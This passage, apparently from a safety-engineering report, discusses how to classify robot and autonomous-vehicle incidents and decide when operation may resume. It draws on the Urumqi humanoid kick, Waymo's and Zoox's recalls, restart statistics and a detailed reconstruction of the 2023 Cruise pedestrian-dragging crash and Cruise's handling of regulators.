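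A mistaken emergency stop has to be classed as low, or people will hesitate to press the button when it matters. Skild's procedure requires a report of any emergency stop, which is a good way to keep a record without blaming the person who pressed the button. The class would rise to medium if the stop made an arm drop an expensive load, and to high if a humanoid fell towards someone. It would also be high if the machine kept moving after the button was pressed, because the emergency stop would have failed. Several mistaken presses of the same button suggest that it is badly placed.

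When a car is stuck in a traffic lane, the traffic around it creates a danger that lasts until someone moves the car or closes the lane. Failure First's collection includes a delivery robot that froze on train tracks, which is dangerous in much the same way. A ladder like Skild's might still treat the stuck car as a missed waypoint, its lowest step, because the car has hit nothing, and ARC would probably treat it as S1 for the same reason. Once the car is out of traffic, the class could fall to medium if the cause is known. The response would be limited to that car if the cause was a flat tyre, but several cars stopping at once would be a reason to consider the whole fleet.

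### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts movements kicked a young boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the robot was probably a Unitree G1, no clear barriers separated it from the children, and the cause of the kick remained unknown. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) reports that the boy doubled over in pain but was not seriously hurt, and that his mother complained that staff were slow to respond. His parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

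The kick is in the high class because of its plausible harm, since it could have hit a smaller child in the head. The injury alone would put it in the medium class.

The cause is disputed. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, reports the parents' claim that staff were controlling the robot and that it was not acting autonomously. If they are right, someone may have ordered the kick at the wrong moment, or started a routine without noticing that the boy was within reach. In either case, investigators would find no technical fault.

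Confirming the parents' account would answer the third question but would be a poor reason to lower the incident's class before the next show. Another child could stand in the same place, and another operator could make the same mistake. Other shows may also lack a barrier, whatever robot or software they use.

Similar injuries suggest that this is a pattern. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a robot that hit a child in the face while dancing in a shopping mall in March, then kept dancing. The Online Citizen also reports that, earlier in 2026, a G1 fell over in front of a crowd, thrashed its limbs and gave a man a bloody nose. The robots may have failed for different reasons, but each was close enough to hit someone.

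ARC would probably put the kick in S3, its highest level, because any harm to a vulnerable person qualifies. The robot would lose its permission to perform at that park. As the proposal stands, though, a second G1 with its own permission could perform there the next day with the audience still unprotected. A company that asked the fourth question would also stop the other shows until each had a barrier that kept the audience beyond the robot's reach, including during planned kicks, with extra room for a stumble or a fall.

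## Deciding when operation may resume

Once the warehouse arm has stopped, its brakes hold and nobody is within reach, the danger is over for now. The arm may still be unable to do its job, and nobody has yet agreed that it should resume. Gao and colleagues distinguish between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task and continuing the task, and point out that achieving one does not guarantee the next.

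Suppose the arm was holding a metal bracket when it swung. The danger ends when the arm is still and the bracket cannot fall. The arm can do the task again once someone has replaced the slipped encoder and put the bracket back in its tray, but it may resume only when the person responsible agrees. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends that a robot resume only after the problem is resolved and the robot's authority to act has been renewed.

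Restarting the software does not necessarily mean the system has recovered. For example, the saved state may still record a bracket in the gripper that a technician removed during the inspection. Gao and colleagues therefore want fresh observations of the robot and its surroundings before the software reuses an old plan.

*CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot assistant that tries to recover from failed grasps. When a grasp fails, the software suspends the main model, moves the arm to get a better view, finds the object and tries to pick it up again. It then measures the width of the gripper to check that it is holding something. A successful recovery only lets the main model continue, and a separate program still judges whether the task is complete. This design suits a dropped cup, but after an unexplained swing of the arm, each of these steps would be another movement by a machine that nobody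 trusts.

### Why a reset must not cause motion

A reset clears a stop and permits a restart, but the machine should stay still until someone gives a separate start command. The person at the control panel may not see the whole cell, and a colleague could be kneeling behind the arm to pick up a bracket. If the reset started the arm, that colleague would have no warning. The arm might also repeat the swing that led to the stop.

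In the Siemens humanoid cell, Ding and colleagues made every stop latch, meaning it stays in force after its trigger has gone. An operator first clears the light curtain or releases the emergency-stop button, then acknowledges the stop on a screen. This follows ISO 13850 and EN 60204-1, which prohibit automatic restarts.

To restart the warehouse arm, the operator would release the stop button, check that the cell is empty, reset the stop and then press start. The reset button should be outside the arm's reach, where the operator can see the whole cell. It should respond only to a new press, because otherwise someone could tape it down and cancel every future stop.

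Some machines may restart automatically after a routine pause. Gao and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 allows this under defined conditions when a robot has stopped because a person was nearby. The reason for the stop is then known, and the system can check that it has gone. This check isn't possible after an unexplained movement, because the cause is unknown. Automatic restarts are also risky when the check is poor. In OSHA's example of the dirty light-beam sensor, the robot struck a worker because a clear beam was enough to set it moving.

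### The conditions for a restart

The following order is an illustration that combines the research literature with ordinary machine-safety practice. It is not a legal requirement.

1. Inspect the machine with its power off.
2. Establish the cause.
3. Make the correction.
4. Test the correction against the original event.
5. Test for new faults that the correction may have introduced.
6. Test every stop again.
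7. Have a named person sign for the restart.
8. Return to normal work in stages.

The inspection should cover more than visible damage. After a fall, the procedure attributed to Skild has staff confirm that the laser scanner sits flush and is clean, and check the position of the cameras. A camera that has turned by 2 degrees misplaces an object 1 metre away by about 3.5 centimetres, which is enough to make the robot miss a grasp. Staff must also file the report before the robot resumes. The procedure does not specify who clears a damaged robot to run again.

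A test against the original event is most convincing when engineers can switch the fault on and off. If the arm swings with the old encoder but not with the new one, under the same load and with the same software, the encoder is very probably the cause. If engineers never reproduced the swing, a series of runs without a failure is much weaker evidence. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, 20 such runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9% at 95% confidence, and 50 runs with a rate of up to 5.8%.

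The stops need retesting because the repair may have changed how well they work. If a heavier gripper lengthens the arm's stopping time from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 16 centimetres before the arm stops, so the light curtain has to move back by at least that much. Abrupt stops during the incident may also have worn the brakes.

The signature should cover a particular machine, software version and set of limits, and it should lapse when any of them changes. The signer should also state what the tests did not establish. For self-driving cars, California's DMV legally requires a company's safety case, its structured argument that the cars are safe enough, to describe how the company investigates incidents and finds root causes. The department also suggests describing how the company tracks damage and returns vehicles to service, but lets the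 company set the conditions for a restart.

A staged return could start with slow movements in an empty cell, then normal speed behind a barrier, then ordinary work with someone watching. The company should decide beforehand what must happen for each stage to end and what would return the arm to the previous one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a restricted mode needs its own explicit limits. For example, the arm might be allowed to carry only empty trays at a quarter of its normal speed, since "running carefully" sets no explicit limit.

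### Matching the conditions to the incident

People would hesitate to press the stop button if every stop led to all eight steps, so the conditions for resuming operation should increase with the class of the incident. The version here extends the illustrative low, medium and high classes.

| Incident | What must happen first | Who decides | How the machine returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: a mistaken emergency stop | A look at the machine and the area around it, then a reset | The on-site operator | At once |
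| Medium: a costly collision with a known cause | Inspection, repair, a test of the repair and a test of the stops | The incident lead | With someone watching for a shift |
| High: an unexplained swing | All eight steps, or a substitute for the missing cause | The architect and a second person from outside the design team | In stages, starting in an empty area |
| Any class, if a regulator has stopped or restricted operation | The same steps, plus evidence that the regulator accepts | The company and then the regulator | Within any limits the regulator keeps |

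A regulator's approval does not replace the company's own decision about whether to resume operation, because the company has the machine, the logs and the engineers, while the regulator sees only a selection of the data. An operator should remain free to stop the machine again even after someone more senior has approved the restart.

### When nobody finds the cause

An investigation can fail to find the cause of an incident, particularly when the controller is learned. The operator can still reduce the danger, but no available measure fully proves that resuming operation is safe.

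| Measure | How it helps | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the suspect parts | Removes the fault if it was in one of them | That any of the old parts was faulty |
| Lower the speed | Reduces the force of a blow and the stopping distance | That the fault is now rarer, or that it will obey the limit |
| Restrict the place | Keeps people out of reach | That the machine will stay inside the boundary |
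| Restrict the task | Avoids the conditions in which the event occurred | That those conditions caused it |
| Add monitoring | Allows a faster stop and a better record | That the monitor will detect the next event, which may look different |
| Retire the function | Ends the danger from that function | That other functions do not share the fault |

Replacing the encoder, brake and drive together gives the best chance of removing a mechanical fault, but it also hides which part was faulty, so engineers should keep the old parts and test them on a bench. A short quiet period afterwards is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the arm used to swing about once every 100 hours and the repair did nothing, it would still have a 37% chance of running 100 hours without a swing, and about a 5% chance of running 300. After a single event, engineers don't know the original rate, so they can't say how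 long a quiet period is enough.

Lower speed is often the most useful limit. At half the speed, the arm has a quarter of the kinetic energy and, with the same braking, needs a quarter of the distance to stop. As with other safety limits, enforcement of the speed limit must not depend on the model or the controller.

In April 2026, Waymo restricted where its robotaxis could drive, although it knew what had gone wrong. An empty robotaxi had detected possible floodwater on a 40-mile-per-hour road, slowed down and driven in. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, the company responded the same day by excluding more of the conditions in which its cars might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. A recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a final remedy in May, when several of its cars ran into floodwater in Atlanta and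 one needed recovery. Waymo then paused service in the city. The restriction may not have covered the Atlanta roads, which is the usual weakness of a restriction based on one event.

The warehouse arm could sensibly resume operation with new parts, a second encoder, a low speed and a fence. If the arm must work at full speed beside people and no independent limit can contain a swing, the company should suspend that use until someone can explain the event.

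### Replacing a motor and retraining a model

Engineers can check a replacement motor against its specification by measuring its torque and heat on a bench. They can then fit it, calibrate the joint and check the stopping distance. The new motor's friction may differ slightly and affect the arm's accuracy, but the effects mostly begin at one joint and follow known physics.

The effects of retraining a model are harder to contain because the same weights produce many behaviours. Training a robot arm not to swing left near a worker might also change how it approaches a shelf on the right. Engineers cannot tell which movements were affected by inspecting the changed weights, so they have to retest the old tasks along with the one that went wrong.

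The number of tests grows quickly. Suppose the model performs 50 tasks, and the company wants 95% confidence that each goes dangerously wrong in fewer than 1% of runs. That takes about 300 runs per task without a dangerous failure, or 15,000 in total. At one minute each, they would occupy one arm for 250 hours. Engineers can run many of these tests in simulation, but only if they have checked that it reproduces the contacts, delays and braking of the real arm.

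A better average score alone is a poor reason to release a new version, because a retrained model could raise its success rate from 90% to 94% and still have acquired one rare, violent movement. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against releasing updates based on average benchmark scores alone. It recommends targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation of the whole system when a change affects core behaviour, the machine's physical powers or people's exposure to hazards. By that standard, retraining will usually require the wider evaluation. Replacing a motor with an equivalent one usually won't, but fitting a stronger motor might, because it lets the arm hit harder.

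Reverting to an earlier model version can be a quicker fix because the company already has test results and operating hours for it. This helps only if the update introduced the fault. If the earlier version was never tested on the task that went wrong, it may have the same weakness.

Robots that keep learning at work pose a further problem because the model in use soon differs from the one that passed the tests. Eide and Holt limit such robots' autonomy under *ARC*. A robot with a frozen model, or one that changes only through tested releases, can reach the second-highest of ARC's six levels. A robot that learns on site can reach the third-highest, and one that learns from a whole fleet can normally reach only the fourth-highest.

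### Rules that an AI writes after an incident

A company can also add a rule that blocks the behaviour without changing the model. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested whether an AI agent could write such rules for itself. In one example, a household agent pours a mug of coffee onto a television that is switched on. Following instructions that developers wrote in advance, it turns off the television and cleans up the liquid. It then abandons the original task and writes a rule against similar plans. The software checks each later plan against this rule before the agent acts.

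The researchers tested the agent on the same 100 risky household tasks three times. It caused 67 incidents in the first round, before it had any rules of this kind. It caused 5 in the second round, with the rules from the first, and 2 in the third, after further changes to the rules. It finished with only 11 rules, so each must have prevented several incidents. Agents that wrote code caused 54 incidents in the first round, 6 in the second, and none in the third.

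These are large reductions, but the experiment took place in a simulated home and the agent met the same tasks in every round. The results therefore show that the rules prevented repeats, but they are much weaker evidence about new hazards. In a separate test on 50 harmless tasks, the system reported no false incidents, though its checks made the tasks take 44% longer. That test did not establish how often the newly written rules would block a harmless plan.

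Xiao and colleagues also had a language model write the rules for detecting incidents, and some were too narrow or too vague. A rule against putting a metal fork in the microwave could miss other metal objects, and a warning that microwaves may cause fires didn't identify a particular mistake. They conclude that people should review and correct the rules a model writes.

Such a rule checks the agent's plan, so it could stop the warehouse arm only if the model had planned the swing. It would not stop a swing caused by a worn joint brake or by a second sender whose commands bypass the model. An operator should treat an AI-written rule like any other correction, which needs testing and a signature.

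### How much 400 hours can prove

*ARC* also gives numerical thresholds for the last stage of a return. Its example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home, working near residents without constant supervision. Eide and Holt would let it move from a provisional to an earned permission after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, counting only interventions that the robot's behaviour made necessary. The robot would also need the 98% score on the fallback ladder and no unresolved incidents of S2 or above.

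A limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours, so a robot with two fails. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, chance strongly affects whether a robot passes.

| True interventions per 100 hours | Average number in 400 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 41% |
| 1 | 4 | 9% |

A robot that needs help twice as often as the threshold allows still passes about four times in ten. If its owner can start a new 400-hour period after each failed one, it has about a 79% chance of passing within three attempts. A robot exactly at the threshold fails about one time in four.

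The same assumptions give an upper bound on the true rate, meaning the highest rate that would still produce a result at least this good 5% of the time. At an hourly rate r, the chance of 400 hours with no interventions is e^(−400r). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a rate of about 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the threshold. With one intervention, which *ARC* allows, the bound is about 1.2 per 100 hours.

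The robot would have to work about 1,200 hours without any intervention, or about 1,900 hours with one, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 0.25. At eight hours a day, 1,200 hours would take 150 working days instead of 50. Three identical robots could collect the hours in parallel, but the pooled total could hide one bad robot, and each *ARC* permission covers a single robot.

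The 98% requirement has a similar weakness. A robot that meets 20 exceptions and handles them all correctly scores 100%, yet its true failure rate could be almost 14%. Showing a true success rate of at least 98% with the same confidence would take about 150 exceptions without a mistake.

The intervention rate also depends on the supervisor. A supervisor who waits to see whether the robot recovers on its own will record fewer interventions than one who acts early, and a company trying to earn a permission may prefer the supervisor who waits. The rate does not measure severity either. Showing that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without such an injury, so a trial of a few months cannot replace physical limits and working stops.

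Eide and Holt hope to calibrate the thresholds with data from a Nordic research programme on robots in elder care. Until then, 400 hours is a reasonable screen for clearly unreliable robots. It is too short to establish the rate it appears to require.

### California's restrictions and reinstatement

When a regulator has stopped a fleet, the company has to persuade it as well. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for self-driving vehicles that have finished testing. The department must normally give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a deployment permit. It can act immediately on certain grounds, including these:

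- The deployment poses an imminent hazard.
- The company has misrepresented information about the safety of its driving system.
- The company has deployed automated functions that it did not disclose in its application.
- The driving system is subject to an open federal recall, in which case the suspension covers only the recalled vehicles.

After an immediate order, the company has five days to request a hearing, and the department must provide one within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. Repeated traffic violations can also lead to a restriction or suspension, as a department spokesperson explains in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

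The department must lift a restriction once it is satisfied with the company's data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies. The same test applies to a suspended or revoked permit. The rule sets no minimum number of miles or trials for meeting this test, although a company that wants to extend an ordinary car permit to new areas or road types must first test for 25,000 miles. The flexibility makes sense because, if a fault appears only at rare road closures, staged closures may be a better test than more miles. But it also makes the decision depend heavily on how closely the department questions the data.

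### Zoox in 2025

In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. No injuries were reported. Zoox paused its driverless operations and announced in early May that it had found the root cause "after analysis and rigorous testing". Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall for 270 robotaxis following Las Vegas collision* (2025) reports that the company updated the software on all its vehicles, including its test fleet, recalled 270 of them and resumed service.

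The sequence closely follows the conditions above and took about a month. Updating the test fleet made sense because those vehicles ran the same software. However, the company's assurance that its testing was rigorous is not independent evidence, and a quick restart after one crash can't show how the software will handle the next unusual encounter.

### Waymo's freeway restart in 2026

Waymo's return to freeways in 2026 was less successful. The company paused freeway rides in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones. Its federal recall report in June described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The cars returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

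On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an imminent hazard. The agency noted that the latest events occurred despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

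The November closure may have exposed a different fault from the one Waymo corrected in the summer. Either way, the evidence for the restart did not cover enough of the situations the cars would meet. A test against the original closures could also have missed the police slowdown, which has no cones or barriers but still requires a car to give up its normal right to proceed.

Rare failures are hard to rule out before a restart. Waymo told Fox Business in May that its cars drive through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, including those on ordinary streets. If one encounter in 100,000 led to an incursion, the fleet would have about three a month. Yet 1,000 staged closures without a failure would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 330. This is a strong argument for returning in stages, with a few cars or with a specialist behind the wheel, and for deciding in advance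 how many new incursions would end the trial.

In November, Waymo went further than the order required and also suspended freeway rides outside California, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. That is the right scope if the cars share the same software. Waymo kept its service on surface streets and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

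Before driverless freeway service can resume in California, Waymo must show the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. On 20 November, the company issued another recall, addressed by a software update, over problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. Hogan reported the next day in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the fleet was still running mainly on local roads and minor highways. The department still has to decide whether the update works.

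## The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. The car belonged to Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with regulators, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into one timeline and draws safety lessons from it.

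Cruise commissioned both investigations. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it interviewed no regulators and did not assess the safety of the cars. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted and omits much of what the car's software detected around the time of the impact. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light. Their findings against the company are therefore more convincing than those in its favour.

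### From the green light to the final stop

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
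|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
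| 1.78 | It halts |
| 1.83 | It moves again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Koopman argues that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that it had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which is when she landed in its lane. If it braked only in response to her landing, it would have had to react instantly, but the software took about half a second.

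Reacting to the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian would have been much more realistic. The robotaxi was tracking both of them and predicted paths consistent with a collision, but its planning software did not consider that they might collide. The last moment to brake came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact, so even a one-second delay would have left enough time. Exponent still concludes that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The published text does not explain how this fits with its figures.

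Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for accelerating while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It did so because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed to protect them, so accelerating was not necessarily illegal, but it left less time to respond to anything unexpected.

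### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and a less urgent response, such as pulling over in the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. The software treated anything smaller than a vehicle as a possible person, so it had to locate the pedestrian but not recognise her. To locate her, it relied on the positions it had recorded just before the impact.

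By then, she was so low and close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers. They could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and classified the run-over as a side impact. It therefore commanded the car to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the car's position as a place to stop. Exponent identifies the false detection of a side impact as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor.

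A camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. The car eventually stopped because a wheel check detected one wheel turning differently from the others while she was trapped. According to Luu, a blogger whose notes on the Quinn Emanuel report reproduce its timeline, the car's systems had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without that false diagnosis, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

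Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault, in the narrow sense of something not working as built, contributed to the crash. Koopman instead describes the problem as functional insufficiencies, meaning that the design could not handle the situation. Staff who inspected the car only for broken parts could therefore have returned it to service the next day.

### What a longer stop would have changed

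According to Koopman's reconstruction, Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then, about three seconds after it had halted, the car was already dragging the pedestrian. If the car had stayed stopped until a person had checked, the first impact and the run-over would still have happened, but the dragging would not. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation or having a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

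A quick remote look might not have been enough, however. The first clip the assistants received was only three seconds long and low in resolution, and their live connection was apparently slightly delayed. An assistant who saw a clear road ahead could have approved the movement without noticing anyone under the car. Keeping the car still until someone had looked underneath would have been safer. The crash blocked one lane anyway, and waiting would have kept it blocked for about 10 to 15 minutes, the time Cruise's support staff took to reach the scene.

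Some rules already require a person to check a car after it has stopped. *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that a qualified person outside the car must find out why it entered a minimal risk condition before the car can leave it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a German ordinance that requires a remote operator to assess the situation after a minimal risk manoeuvre. Such rules might not have prevented the dragging, because the Cruise car was still trying to reach its minimal risk condition when it moved. To protect someone in the pedestrian's position, such a rule has to apply from the first halt after a collision.

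Koopman's main criticism of the minimal risk condition is that it doesn't guarantee minimal risk, despite its name. The standard definition requires only a stable stop, and the document that contains it excludes safety from its scope. A car could therefore satisfy the definition after dragging someone to the kerb. Koopman argues that a car must not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it, is unambiguous.

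Cruise had reason to want its cars out of the way quickly, because they had repeatedly blocked traffic and interfered with emergency crews. In August 2023, a long line of them clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach. Koopman suggests that criticism of these events may have influenced the design, but this is an inference. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives it some support, since it describes the post-collision manoeuvre as intended to minimise both safety risks and "other disruption". The danger of moving after a collision can go unnoticed until someone is under the car, whereas a blocked street draws complaints the same day.

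### From "Sev-1" to "Sev-0"

Cruise classified minor collisions as Sev-1 and major incidents involving a death or at least a moderate injury as Sev-0. The crash was clearly a Sev-0, but Cruise took two hours to classify it as one.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The robotaxi hits and drags the pedestrian |
| 9:31 p.m. | A bystander's call alerts emergency dispatchers |
| 9:37 p.m. | Rescuers speak to remote staff through the car and ask them to keep it still |
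| 9:40 p.m. | Firefighters use heavy rescue tools to free her |
| 9:49 p.m. | Cruise labels the crash Sev-1 |
| 11:31 p.m. | Cruise raises it to Sev-0 and pages up to 200 more employees |
| 2:14 a.m. | A full video of the crash becomes available, but nobody receives an alert |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues that the car moved after the collision |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive the full video |

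Firefighters were already freeing a woman from under the car nine minutes before Cruise labelled the crash a minor collision. Koopman calls this label unexplained. Quinn Emanuel writes that the remote assistants had described the crash as minor. But the meeting notes that Luu reproduces contain only the phrase "detected as a minor collision", which could refer to detection by the car's software. If so, the mistake that made the car move may also have led staff to underrate the incident.

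Either way, a rule that classified incidents by harm would have avoided the problem. It would put any incident with a person trapped under a car in the highest class, whatever the cause and whatever the car's software reported. To apply it, the on-call staff needed to know only that someone was trapped, which the remote assistants knew by 9:37 at the latest.

The assistants may have known much more, but it is uncertain how much they understood at the time. In an internal review, one recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the robotaxi's bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these accounts only after Cruise's layoffs in December. One assistant then declined an interview and the other did not reply. The first account also conflicts with Exponent's reconstruction, in which the pedestrian landed face down on the road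 before the robotaxi reached her.

Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called emergency services. The company was lucky that a bystander did. Remote staff should make that call themselves as soon as they have any reason to suspect an injury.

### An abandoned playbook and a missing handover

Cruise's written playbook for Sev-0 incidents assigned roles, including an incident commander, and covered mobilising staff, stabilising the scene, assessing the problem and recovering over the following weeks. At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had "aborted" the playbook because it was "too manually intensive", and other evidence seemed to support this.

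More than 200 people passed through an online "war room". They soon concentrated on rebutting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. Cruise had a video that proved those reports wrong, but the effort distracted people from finding out what the car had done next. Quinn Emanuel concluded that there was "no captain of the ship". Senior leaders closed the war room less than 24 hours after the crash.

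A plan that is too laborious to follow at midnight needs to be shorter. A one-page plan naming the incident lead, the people to call and the questions to ask them would have been more useful than a detailed plan that nobody followed. Koopman also recommends regular practice. An unnamed former industry executive told Luu that companies get good at handling incidents by dealing with a steady stream of small ones, which is another reason for a broad internal reporting list.

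The people who had seen the most did not tell those managing the crisis. At the scene, a contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled. Cruise told the contractor to bring the phone to its offices instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel, apparently to protect the pedestrian's privacy. The pictures reached the company's incident database at 2:23 a.m. The full video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but the system sent an alert only after it had processed all the car's data, which took another four hours.

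Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out what had happened from data at the remote-assistance centre. He sent his message at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the assistants had connected to the car. A phone call to the assistants at 9:45 p.m. might have established what had happened, but Quinn Emanuel found no indication that anyone at Cruise asked them what they saw until an internal review on 10 October.

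Koopman recommends that the response plan specify each handover and the information it must include, with a written log and any bad news highlighted. The plan should also cover preserving evidence. Cruise downloaded the car's data, but the reports do not describe any methodical effort to preserve its configuration or the communication logs. Those logs could have shown who first called the crash minor.

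### The decision to keep the fleet running

Early in the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until a quick fix was ready. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case".

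In more than 5 million miles of driving, this was the first crash in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian. But with one such event over that distance, the true rate could be as high as about one per million miles, at 95% confidence.

Over the next three weeks, Cruise made a better estimate by reviewing old driving data and running simulations. It concluded on 26 October that the problem could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. If we assume for illustration that the fleet drove 50,000 miles a day, that is one every 200 to 2,000 days. The chance of another during the 23 days between the leaders' decision and Cruise's decision to pause would then have been roughly 1% to 11%.

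Cruise could have put safety drivers back in its cars while the engineers worked on a fix, so it did not have to accept that risk to keep the service open. It did keep a supervised fleet running after it paused driverless service. The case for a stand-down was strong because the whole driverless fleet shared the faulty software. Koopman adds that a stand-down could have improved Cruise's credibility with regulators.

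California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. The DMV cited the danger to the public and Cruise's failure to disclose that the car had moved after its first stop. To get the permits back, Cruise had to provide a root-cause analysis, show how it had tested its changes, and explain why it had not shared complete data at the start.

Cruise paused its driverless service in every city two days later. On 2 November it recalled 950 driving systems to update their collision-detection software. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The company installed the update first on cars with safety drivers and promised to update the driverless fleet before returning it to service.

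### Cruise's defence

Cruise argued that a human driver had started the crash and that nobody could reasonably have predicted the rest. This is largely fair for the first impact. Police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault, and Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver in the robotaxi's position would probably have hit the pedestrian too.

The defence is much weaker for the dragging. Exponent itself says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, expecting the car to predict a pedestrian's path better than a person could but excusing its slow reaction because a person would have been slow too.

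Other people's mistakes are a normal part of driving, so a robotaxi has to respond reasonably to them. Koopman accepts that the Nissan's driver behaved badly, but argues that blaming the driver does not help engineers find what to improve in the robotaxi. It is unusual for a pedestrian to tumble over one car and land in front of another, but engineers did not need to foresee that to write a rule that a car stays still after it may have hit someone.

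### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met federal and state regulators on 3 October. In a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, but the presenter's home internet kept failing, and nobody told the regulators what they might have missed.

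After the meeting with the DMV, the same lawyer wrote to a colleague that no regulator "has really clued in" that the car had moved after running over the pedestrian, according to Luu. City officials watched the video that afternoon without technical problems and asked about the movement right away. Meanwhile, Cruise was still telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

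At the time, the federal crash-reporting order required a report within one day, an update after ten days, and a description of what happened after the crash. The current rule sets a five-day deadline. Cruise's first two reports did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A paralegal drafted both, and a senior lawyer and the communications director approved the first. After GM pressed Cruise to be more thorough, the third report, in November, mentioned that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward.

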